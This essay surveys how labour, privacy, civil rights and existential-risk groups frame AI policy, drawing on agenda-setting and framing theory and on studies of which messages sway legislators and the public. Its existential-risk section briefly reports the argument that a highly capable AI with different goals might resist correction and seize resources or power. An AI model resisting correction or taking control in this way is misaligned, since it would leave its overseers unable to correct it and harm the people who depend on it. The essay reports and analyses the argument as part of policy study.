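# How civil society coalitions shape the agenda of AI risk governance

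## The groups and what they want from AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards and institutional rules for how people build and use AI systems. Governments and companies write most of these rules. Civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, tries to influence them, and above all to influence which dangers lawmakers deal with first. Trade unions, privacy campaigners, civil rights organisations and groups that fear human extinction have taken part, sometimes as allies and sometimes as rivals. They have campaigned for city bans on facial recognition in the United States, changes to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and better conditions for the workers who screen social media posts. They have also campaigned over whether US states may regulate AI.

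Only a minority of civil society organisations work on AI policy. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a 2026 survey by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, 17 percent of respondents said their organisation tries to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. Nearly half did no such work, and about a third wanted to. Respondents cited a shortage of money and technical staff as obstacles, and 45 percent cited secrecy about when and how institutions use AI systems. Visa rules and travel costs also keep organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America out of international meetings. The best-known groups in the field are mostly American and European.

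### Labour groups

Labour groups are trade unions and other organisations of workers. Unions have bargained over new machinery for more than a century, and they treat AI as the latest case. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, has 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers. It created a Technology Institute in 2021 and a task force on state AI laws in 2025. Some of its state bodies, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, are also active in their own right.

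Labor groups are most concerned about workers losing control over their work and losing their jobs. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles. The federation wants to stop employers from punishing workers for not smiling enough, for example, or using surveillance systems that alert managers when somebody says the word "union". It wants employers to negotiate before they introduce AI and to give notice of job cuts. It also wants a person to review automated decisions, and workers to be able to appeal those on pay, scheduling, discipline, hiring and firing. Companies would have to get consent from actors, writers and other creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work.

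Collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates a contract on behalf of a whole workforce, comes first on that list. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief from the Economic Policy Institute, recommends remedies including the PRO Act, a federal bill to make it easier to form unions. The institute, a pro-labour think tank, produces the series that includes this brief with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and two other groups. American unions wanted the PRO Act before AI became a political issue, so a good part of labour's AI policy consists of older demands that unions now link to AI.

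Not all unions see the AI industry as a threat. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades already profit from data centre construction, while other unions focus on protecting their members. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) finds that many unions have reasons to back AI companies, despite predictions of heavy job losses.

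### Privacy and civil rights groups

Privacy groups are concerned first with surveillance and personal data. In the United States, the leading groups date from the early 1990s, when activists and officials were arguing over wiretapping and encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) began in 1990 and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in 1994. EPIC's *About Us* page lists abuses including mass surveillance, browser tracking, demographic profiling and "data discrimination". The main European body, European Digital Rights (EDRi), dates from 2002 and now has more than 50 member organisations, including EFF, which joined in 2007.

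Privacy groups typically ask governments to limit the data that institutions may collect and to ban the worst uses. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, an EDRi representative described the network's aim on AI as "some limits to the most harmful uses".

Civil rights groups are mainly concerned with discrimination and equal treatment. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) dates from 1909, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella body for national organisations, from 1950. When lenders, landlords, employers and police forces began to use software to make or guide decisions, these groups' existing campaigns on issues such as lending and policing became partly about algorithms. The Algorithmic Justice League, by contrast, began with the technology. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in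 2016 after studying errors in software that analyses faces.

Civil rights groups are concerned first with unequal treatment. An AI system that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them, and a rejected person rarely sees enough of the system to prove it. These groups therefore ask for tests that compare results across races, sexes and other groups, enforcement of existing discrimination law against automated decisions, and an end to the use of systems that fail these tests.

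In practice the two kinds of group overlap. The American Civil Liberties Union, a large US legal advocacy organisation, belongs to both. In their 2014 principles on large-scale data analysis, the Leadership Conference and its allies asked for both fair automated decisions and more individual control over personal information.

In Brussels, the two mostly work as a single "digital rights" camp, and the term "rights groups" covers both. EDRi's staff reflect this mix. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, Chander, who led EDRi's work on the EU's AI Act, describes her background in anti-racist organising, and Jakubowska describes her work on biometric data, such as measurements of faces and other bodily traits. The signatories of AlgorithmWatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement on the law, are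 similarly mixed. They include the British privacy campaign Big Brother Watch, the Belgian Disability Forum, a network that monitors violence at borders, and a German association of hackers.

### Existential-risk groups

Existential-risk groups are mainly concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Engineers do not know how to guarantee that an AI system will pursue the goals they intend, and these groups argue that a system much more capable than people, with different goals, might resist correction and take control of resources that people need to live. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces this concern to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014.

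Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014 and the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The last two reached a wide public with open letters in 2023. The Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These groups' demands range from compulsory testing of the most capable models before release to a halt in their development. They all focus on the few companies that build the most powerful systems, while the other three kinds of group look mainly at the many institutions that use AI.

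Relations with the other camps have often been poor, and the quarrel has roots among researchers. Bo and colleagues describe two research communities that took shape from the mid-2010s: "AI safety", which grew out of worry about extinction, and "AI ethics", which grew out of older work on how technology affects society. Critics accused the safety researchers of drawing on a closed circle with shared beliefs, in particular effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. The safety field has since taken in more work on governance and social systems. Bo and colleagues also cite a classification of four ways the two communities deal with each other: open confrontation, mutual neglect, separate coexistence, and attempts to build bridges. Campaigners are a separate group from researchers,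 but their organisations cite the same literature and have adopted some of the researchers' grievances.

The vocabulary of existential risk, at least, has spread to organized labor. When the AFL-CIO launched its AI principles, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California federation, argued for state laws on AI at work, saying that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity".

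Consumer groups, such as the European association BEUC, bring complaints about unsafe products and unfair contracts. Common Sense Media, a US group, campaigns on children's use of technology. Religious bodies such as the Southern Baptist Convention have adopted positions on AI, and conservative organisations such as the Institute for Family Studies object to what technology companies offer to children and families. Support from these religious and conservative groups can matter a good deal in a US legislature, because they have influence with Republican members whom unions and civil rights groups seldom persuade.

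### Agendas, frames and coalitions

The agenda is the set of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. It is always much shorter than the list of problems people want solved, because governments have limited attention and resources (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). The best-known account of how a problem reaches the agenda is in a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He distinguished three "streams" that run largely independently. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should deal with. In the second, specialists and campaigners work out proposals. The third is politics, which covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Now and then the three meet in a short "policy window", and the problem moves on to the agenda.

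Suppose a newspaper reveals that a welfare agency's software has wrongly stopped payments to thousands of families. A campaign group has had a bill on human review of such decisions ready for two years, and a newly elected government wants to be seen to act. For a few months, the bill has a chance that it lacked before and may not have again. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put time and money into linking a solution to a problem at such moments. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the entrepreneur's task as showing that a preferred solution fits a problem already under discussion.

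Later scholars have qualified Kingdon's model. Signé's review includes Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster or scandal does not open a window by itself, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Other work in the review separates the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from a second one in which officials decide, since many issues get through only the first. Large technology firms can also act in all three streams at once by promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions and paying for lobbying. A more basic complaint is that researchers use Kingdon's terms loosely. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of some 300 articles, which found that researchers shared a vocabulary but defined the terms differently. The model is more useful for putting events in order afterwards than for predicting which issue will succeed.

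A frame is a way of presenting an issue that says what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Most scholars cite the definition in *Framing* (Entman 1993), that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, so what a speaker leaves out counts as much as what the speaker includes. Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, 22 percent did. Entman adds that a frame in a text may not affect its readers, who bring settled ideas of their own.

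A coalition is a group of separate organisations that work together toward a shared policy goal. A union and a privacy group that lobby together for one bill form a coalition, even if they disagree about everything else.

*Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), an address to American political scientists, argues that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people take part, because anyone who joins changes the balance, whatever they do. The losing side therefore has reason to widen the audience and "appeal to public authority for relief", while the winning side has reason to keep the matter private. A warehouse worker who cannot win an argument with a manager about a productivity algorithm may do better before a legislature, where voters, journalists and other organisations can join in. Schattschneider counted privacy, along with free enterprise, among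 the ideas that keep conflicts out of public hands, but privacy groups now often use it as a reason for government to step in.

Schattschneider also saw a danger for campaigners in the way conflicts compete for attention. A larger conflict can push a smaller one aside without anybody arguing against it, so two groups that agree on every point may still be rivals.

### One hiring system, four problems

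A large employer might buy an AI system that scores each job applicant's application and recorded video interview, then rejects the lower-scoring half before anyone has looked at their applications or interviews. Each kind of group would describe this case differently.

| Group | The problem | What government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | The employer brought in the system without negotiating, and nobody answers for a rejection | Require bargaining, human review and a right of appeal |
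| Privacy | The supplier collects and keeps recordings of faces and voices that applicants had no real choice about giving | Limit the data, and ban the analysis of faces in hiring |
| Civil rights | The system rejects disabled, older or Black applicants more often than others | Require tests for unequal results, and enforce discrimination law |
| Existential-risk | People are handing decisions to systems that they cannot inspect or overrule | Control the most capable models, on which such products may run |

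The last row fits least well. Bo and colleagues list "gradual disempowerment" through AI-mediated decisions among the harms that researchers now study, so there is a link between the hiring tool and existential risk. Most existential-risk campaigners would still leave the tool to others and spend their time on the companies that train the largest models.

The other three descriptions can all be true at once, and one law could address all three. A duty to tell applicants how the system works would help every group in the table. The AFL-CIO's principles already combine three of the rows by demanding consent to data collection, human review, and a bar on systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability. But the remedies can conflict. To check whether the system rejects disabled applicants more often, an auditor needs to know who is disabled, and a privacy group may not want the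 supplier to hold that information. A union that wins a say over the tool may accept the employer keeping it, while a privacy group wants it gone. And a legislator with time for one AI bill this year has to choose between regulating hiring software and regulating the most powerful models.

It is easier to establish when these groups compete or ally than whether either changes what governments do. For *Beyond Code* (2024), Ki, Long and colleagues interviewed six representatives of civil society organisations that had followed the negotiations on the EU AI Act or on a parallel treaty of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. They concluded that groups with little formal access could still influence the rules by shaping the agenda through advocacy and public pressure. Six people's accounts of their own work are thin evidence for this, since a government that adopts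 a group's proposal may have planned to do so anyway.

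## How each group defines the problem

The four descriptions of the hiring system differ most in whom they blame, from the employer to the company that trained the underlying model. Sociologists who study social movements have a theory of how groups come to describe the same thing so differently. Benford and Snow, who helped start this field of research in the 1980s, review it in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000).

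Framing scholars start from the premise that a grievance does not become a campaign by itself. Activists have to convince people that a situation is wrong and that somebody could change it, while opponents, journalists and officials describe it in other ways. A frame is narrower than an ideology, which is a broad and lasting set of beliefs. Activists build a frame for a particular purpose, either drawing on an ideology or opposing one, so people with very different politics can use the same frame to campaign on AI.

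### The three tasks

Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing names the problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part.

Groups that agree something is dangerous can still disagree about who or what is to blame. Benford found this in the American movement for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s. Its member groups all feared nuclear war but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. AI campaigners have a similar range of possible causes to disagree about.

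A group's diagnosis also limits which remedies it finds reasonable. Someone who traces a biased system to poor data will ask for better data, but someone who traces it to police power will not. Groups that agree on the problem can still disagree about the remedy. The US campaign against the death penalty split into abolitionists, who wanted to end executions, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. The two groups stayed in contact because each knew it needed the other.

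To persuade people to act, activists in the disarmament movement argued that the threat was severe and urgent, that action could work, and that taking part was a duty. But the more they stressed how terrible and how near nuclear war was, the less they believed that they could prevent it, and they dealt with this by appealing to duty. Existential-risk groups, which describe the largest harm possible, probably face the same difficulty.

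Where Benford and Snow list three tasks, Entman says that framing can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. For example, American news reports during the cold war treated foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and favoured US support for the other side. Entman was writing about communication in general, so the list does not include urging people to take part. Benford and Snow's tasks do include this, so they suit campaign groups better.

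Entman also notes that once most people have accepted a term such as "affirmative action", a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. Rights groups in Brussels faced this problem in 2021, when the European Commission's draft AI Act sorted AI systems into levels of risk. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (EDRi, Access Now and colleagues, 2021), a statement by 114 organisations, called the current form of this approach "dysfunctional" because the danger of a system depends partly on where and how people use it. Yet many of its amendments would only move systems to a higher level or make the lists easier to update. Lawmakers were already working with the Commission's text and would have found a proposal in other terms hard to use.

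### The groups' own accounts

The privacy and civil rights accounts in the table come from the same statement because the two kinds of group drafted it together. The labour account comes from the AFL-CIO's principles and from Lorena Gonzalez's remarks at their launch. The existential-risk account comes from *The Problem*, a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Oldenburg and Papyshev quote and analyse this text in *The Stories We Govern By*.

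| Group | Who or what is to blame | Remedy | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employers who bring in AI without negotiating and use it to watch and punish workers | Bargaining before AI comes in, notice of job cuts, human review and a right of appeal | Unregulated AI is an "existential threat" to workers, the public and humanity |
| Privacy | Police forces, other public bodies and companies that identify or profile people by their bodies | A ban on remote biometric identification by anyone, live or afterwards, and on emotion recognition | Some practices are incompatible with EU rights and values |
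| Civil rights | Imbalances of power that AI makes worse, and organisations that use AI without checking its effects | An assessment of the effect on rights before each high-risk use, and rights to an explanation and a legal remedy | Harm already falls most heavily on marginalised people |
| Existential-risk | Laboratories and researchers who do not take the danger seriously | International action to halt or strictly regulate development, with an "off switch" | A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity |

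Labour groups can identify a culprit most easily, because workers know who their employer is, and a union can itself help enforce the remedy. Rights groups have more culprits to name, because the police, a border agency and a supermarket may all use similar software. Spreading blame across many targets can weaken a campaign. Benford and Snow cite a survey of Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

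In MIRI's account, governments, militaries or laboratories that controlled a superintelligence would gain power for a while, but the system itself would eventually hold it and everyone would lose. By contrast, labour, privacy and civil rights groups all describe a stronger party harming a weaker one, which sociologists call an injustice frame. Such frames are common in movements that seek political or economic change. The sociologist William Gamson once argued that every movement needs one, but Benford and Snow found little support for that. Existential-risk groups may not need one, since they can appeal to everyone's self-interest, but they have no particular group of victims to organise.

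### Where the remedies meet and where they clash

The groups agree more on remedies than on what the problem is. All four kinds of group want checks on AI systems. Unions want a person to review automated decisions. EDRi and colleagues wanted any organisation that uses a high-risk system to assess its effects beforehand and put the results in a public database. The assessment would cover the people affected, their fundamental rights, access for disabled people and the environment. Existential-risk groups want compulsory tests of the most capable models before release.

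A legislator could call all of this auditing, but the groups want audits to check different things at different points in the AI supply chain. The rights groups complained that the Commission's draft put most duties on developers and few on the organisations that use AI. Existential-risk groups want developers to have most of the duties, because they think a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whoever uses it. A law that required audits at only one end of the chain would give some of the allies little of what they want.

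Groups with quite different fears could also support the same liability clause. The rights groups asked for a right to go to court, alone or collectively, and for a procedure that would let public interest organisations trigger an investigation by lodging a complaint. A union's right of appeal applies the same idea to the workplace. Compensation would be useless after human extinction, so liability can help existential-risk groups only indirectly, by making companies more careful after smaller accidents.

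Every camp also prefers binding rules to company promises, but it is harder to settle who should write them. EDRi and colleagues objected that the draft left political decisions to European standards organisations, which they described as opaque private bodies dominated by industry. They wanted standards to cover only technical matters, and civil society to have seats where experts draft them. Oldenburg and Papyshev associate leading writers on existential risk with government by experts, at the expense of wider democratic debate. If that is right, the two camps could support the same binding standard and still disagree about who should sit on the committee that writes it.

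The RhetAI Coalition's newsletter article *Artificial Intelligence, the Consolidation of Power, and (Resisting) the Political Order* distinguishes organisations that want to make AI better or more just, those that write guardrails for developers, and those that want development to stop. One group it discusses is Data 4 Black Lives, an American organisation that challenges discriminatory uses of algorithms and promotes "responsible data science" to benefit Black communities.

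Asking for better data can conflict with asking for a ban. If a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones, a group that sees the problem as unequal error can ask the supplier to fix it, but a group that sees the problem as surveillance has reason to fear the improved version more, because it would track everybody equally well. Many of the 114 organisations in Brussels that chose a ban work on discrimination, so civil rights groups do not always favour more accurate systems over a ban. But a campaign that opens with evidence about error rates makes it easy for opponents to respond by promising a more accurate system.

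A government could halt the development of advanced AI and also ban particular uses of AI. But a halt would leave in place the scheduling, hiring and policing software that the other groups complain about, most of which needs no frontier model. The building trades would also lose work on data centres. A ban on police face recognition would not stop the largest laboratories from developing advanced AI.

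### Joining frames

Groups can adjust their frames to win over supporters or each other. Benford and Snow describe four ways of doing this: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

Bridging connects compatible frames that were previously unconnected. In the late 1980s, West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the campaign, suggested that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, as long as people can plausibly connect the problems.

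*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a recent example from AI policy. Its organisers present it as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI. The endorsers include the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it. "Humans in charge" suits both a union that wants a manager to answer for a dismissal and a campaigner who fears losing control of a superintelligence. The phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, and a union and an employer would disagree about that.

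Amplification means stressing a value that the audience already holds. EDRi and colleagues argued that the police exemptions in the Commission's draft were so broad that they undermined the necessity and proportionality tests in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which already binds EU lawmakers. Benford and Snow think amplification matters especially to movements whose supporters differ greatly from the people they want to help. This was true of some of the 114 groups, which wanted to protect asylum seekers, who cannot vote in the EU.

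Extension widens a frame to include other people's concerns. The same statement covered disability access and the greenhouse gas emissions of AI systems, and its signatories included a British union of app drivers and couriers. Gonzalez's remark about a threat to "humanity" similarly extended labour's case. Researchers have found that extension causes quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, members themselves extended the frame in ways their leaders disliked.

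Transformation is harder because it means changing how people understand something. Benford and Snow's example is a Black feminist collective that used crime statistics and academic research to counter myths about rape. The Commission's draft of the AI Act banned manipulative systems only if they caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The rights groups wanted to delete that condition, arguing that undermining a person's autonomy is itself a harm. A legislator who accepted this would understand harm differently, and the ban would cover many more systems.

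These terms are better at describing what campaigners do than at explaining who wins. Benford and Snow admit that many studies of contests between frames come close to a circular argument, in which the winners won because their frame appealed to people more. Benford (1997) had already called for systematic empirical studies. By 2000 the two could name one such study of outcomes, which compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities. Six combinations of conditions led to success, and a clear diagnosis or remedy appeared in them more often than any other condition. This gives the theory some support, but the sample was small and the issue was very different from AI. Separate experiments have tested which AI frames persuade people.

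### Who talks about AI in the same terms

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, measured how much room campaigners' frames get in public debate, which campaigners' own documents do not show. Their study covers Germany from November 2017 to November 2019, a year on either side of the government's national AI strategy. They hand-coded 6,421 statements from speeches in the federal parliament, organisations' submissions to a government consultation, and articles in two national newspapers.

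They turned the statements into a discourse network, a diagram of who talks about what. A coder reads each text for statements about AI by politicians, ministries, companies, scientists or interest groups. For each statement, the coder records the speaker, the organisation and its type, the date, and the policy issue, chosen from a standard list that includes labour, health and civil rights. If a Green member of parliament says that AI could help to protect forests, that makes one link between the Greens and the environment. Each organisation and each issue is a point in the diagram, and the line between an organisation and an issue gets heavier as more documents contain that link.

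To correct for repetition, the researchers counted an issue only once per speaker in any document. For parliament and the newspapers, they also adjusted the ties for how active each speaker was, because some speakers get more airtime than others. They then used software to pick out the strongest ties.

Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. Every party in parliament tied it to technology and business. Each party also raised its usual subjects: the Greens discussed the environment and transport, the Left civil rights and social welfare, and the Social Democrats labour and education. In the newspapers, the health ministry talked only about health and the transport ministry only about transport. Civil rights, labour and consumer protection were less prominent than innovation.

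Lemke and colleagues expected citizen groups to concentrate on subjects such as civil rights and the environment, but in the consultation these groups also had a strong tie to technology. Companies, business associations and scientists were more active there, and they mostly linked AI to innovation, business and education. Business and citizen groups seldom confronted each other because they mostly talked about different subjects.

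The researchers also automatically counted issue words in all 4,038 documents and compared the order of priorities in each setting with that in the national strategy. A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement.

| Setting | Documents | Statements coded by hand | Correlation with the national strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government consultation | 817 | 3,762 | 0.90 |
| Newspapers | 2,865, of which 281 coded by hand | 578 | 0.77 |
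| Parliament | 356 | 2,081 | 0.51 |

The strategy most resembles the consultation in which business was most active, but this does not show that business got its way. The people who sent in comments were responding to parts of the planned strategy, so the government had largely chosen their topics. The coders also recorded which issue a speaker raised, but not what the speaker wanted done about it. A union that demands a veto over AI at work and an employers' association that wants employers to be free to use it as they choose would both be linked to "labour" and appear close together in the discourse network.

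The study also ends more than three years before the open letters of 2023, and the standard list of issues has no heading for human extinction. An existential-risk group would probably have been classified under technology, along with the companies it opposes.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, found that industry's language was just as dominant elsewhere. The study covers 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Most of the discussion used four metaphors: a journey, a race, a war and a building project. Stone argues that companies choose such language deliberately and advocates do not, so the public ends up thinking in industry's terms. Intentions are hard to infer from a text, but the metaphors do affect how a remedy sounds, because proposing a halt during a race sounds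 like proposing to lose.

In their 2025 comparison, Oldenburg and Papyshev closely read three manifestos. Besides MIRI's *The Problem*, they chose the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) to represent accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent scholars critical of the industry. For each, they asked what future its author wants, who gains and who loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

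MIRI's aim is human survival, while Andreessen wants growth and sees regulators and sceptics as the main obstacle. His dismissal of critics as "Luddites" or "communists" is what Benford calls counterframing, an attempt to discredit the other side's version of events. DAIR's researchers want technology that is accountable to marginalised communities, and they count refusing to build a harmful system as an achievement.

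Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present AI's course as largely fixed, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. Their own readings only partly support this conclusion. MIRI calls for a halt, which makes sense only if people can still stop. DAIR's researchers, as Oldenburg and Papyshev observe, do not treat AI as inevitable and think communities can reshape or reject it. The charge of fatalism rests more on other critical scholars they cite. One text per camp is also a small sample, as they acknowledge by calling the study a snapshot, and none of the three texts comes from a union or a privacy group.

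*Game changer* (Wang, 2024) examined the topics of testimony to the US Congress in 2023 and of AI manifestos, and used semantic network analysis to map the connections between words in these texts. It found sharp divisions between several "pro-tech" groups, which stressed innovation and economic benefits, and several "pro-rights" groups, which stressed human rights and safety. Wang's division puts safety and rights on the same side, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev set the fear of extinction against concern for present harms.

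The difference comes partly from method. Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted their texts by attitude to risk before they began, so they were bound to find that the camps disagreed about risk. "Safety" in congressional testimony can also mean anything from a faulty product to human extinction. Still, both findings can be accurate. To a company that wants no new rules, a union, a privacy group and an existential-risk group are all opponents. Their disagreements with each other appear when lawmakers ask which rules to write, as they did in Brussels, where rights groups and existential-risk groups formed separate camps.

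## Which frames move the public and legislators

In 2000, Benford and Snow could name only one systematic study of which frames succeed. Researchers have since tested messages about AI on state legislators and the public, and compared what members of Congress tweet about AI with what the public and the press write. Some of their results conflict because they measured different things, including clicks on a link, tweets, preferences and opinions.

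### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, ran a field experiment with a nonpartisan AI think tank. They emailed the offices of more than 7,300 US state legislators, sending each office one of six emails at random. The emails told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. Each also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

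The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the plain description and stories raised it by 34 percent, and treats the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about competition with legislators of both parties. Legislators responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with little experience of AI law.

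For a civil rights group, one well-documented wrongful arrest may get a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet does, and documenting the case costs much less than running a research department.

The percentages are relative, however. If 5 in 100 offices responded to the plain email, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to fewer than 7. A click takes little effort, may have come from an assistant, and does not commit a legislator to a vote. The emails came from a neutral think tank, and a union or a group that wants to halt AI development might get fewer responses. None of the emails raised human extinction. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT's release, when the subject was less partisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe how party conflict entered a field that at first looked bipartisan.

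### The public, the press and Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used observational data rather than an experiment to study who leads whom in framing AI. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used keyword lists to identify three frames in each text. The innovation frame stresses economic growth, the ethics frame stresses matters such as bias and rights, and the competition frame stresses rivalry with China. A text could contain more than one frame.

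Schiff then estimated how much one group's messages tended to rise in weeks when another's rose. The table shows the increase in Congress's tweets when messages from the public, or articles in the newspaper, rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies. The p-value is the probability of a link at least this strong if no real link existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

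| Frame | Rise in Congress's tweets when the public tweets more | Rise in Congress's tweets when the newspaper writes more |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

Congress had little effect in the other direction, since a similar rise in its tweets was associated with only 2.4 percent more tweets from the public. A further model that included all three groups and allowed for delays of up to two weeks gave similar results.

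Schiff concludes that the public influences how much Congress talks about AI, but has no special influence when it raises ethics. That is disappointing for campaigns that rely on public concern about bias or privacy. But the ethics result is only weak evidence of no influence, because members of Congress sent just 413 tweets with an ethics frame in three years, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real effect of 13 percent.

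People who tweet with #AI are also not representative of the wider public. Schiff thinks they are probably more interested in innovation than the academics and civil society groups who specialise in AI ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets that concerned ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something other than the hashtag's users must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics. It could have been researchers, campaign groups or scandals, but the data cannot separate their effects, and Schiff warns that his models cannot establish causes.

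### Jobs, children and extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

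The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Someone might have to choose between messages about job losses, a child's friendship with a chatbot, a biological weapon and the end of humanity. On an ordinary scale many people would call all four important, but here they had to rank some above others.

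Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also got the most consistent scores, so their wording mattered less. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

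Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent catastrophe and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious reason to want existential risk to do badly, which makes the result more credible. But the method only compares messages with each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. The study also tested only three messages about extinction, so poor wording in one could have lowered the theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a message about a user who comes to doubt reality after treating AI as a therapist did very badly. Finally, respondents chose between sentences on a screen and were not asked to sign anything.

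### Explaining bias

Rights groups face a different difficulty, because many people believe that computers are impartial. The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that advises campaigners on language, has studied how to change this belief. The experiments behind its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) involved 7,867 US adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Some read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about AI, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

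The FrameWorks Institute tested a message that AI echoes society's biases because it is trained on society's data. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75 percent compared with the control group, too little to rule out chance. A version adding that powerful people have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests raised agreement by 6.5 percent. A message that AI amplifies bias, as a loudspeaker amplifies sound, reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent. Explaining how people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results weakened the belief that AI does not need humans.

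These effects are small, and FrameWorks compared 32 messages with the control group on several sets of questions, so a few differences would pass the usual significance test by chance. FrameWorks also asked participants whether they supported policies such as a right to sue AI companies and yearly checks for bias, but its published graphs show only changes in understanding. They don't show whether people who understand the echo metaphor are any more likely to support a law.

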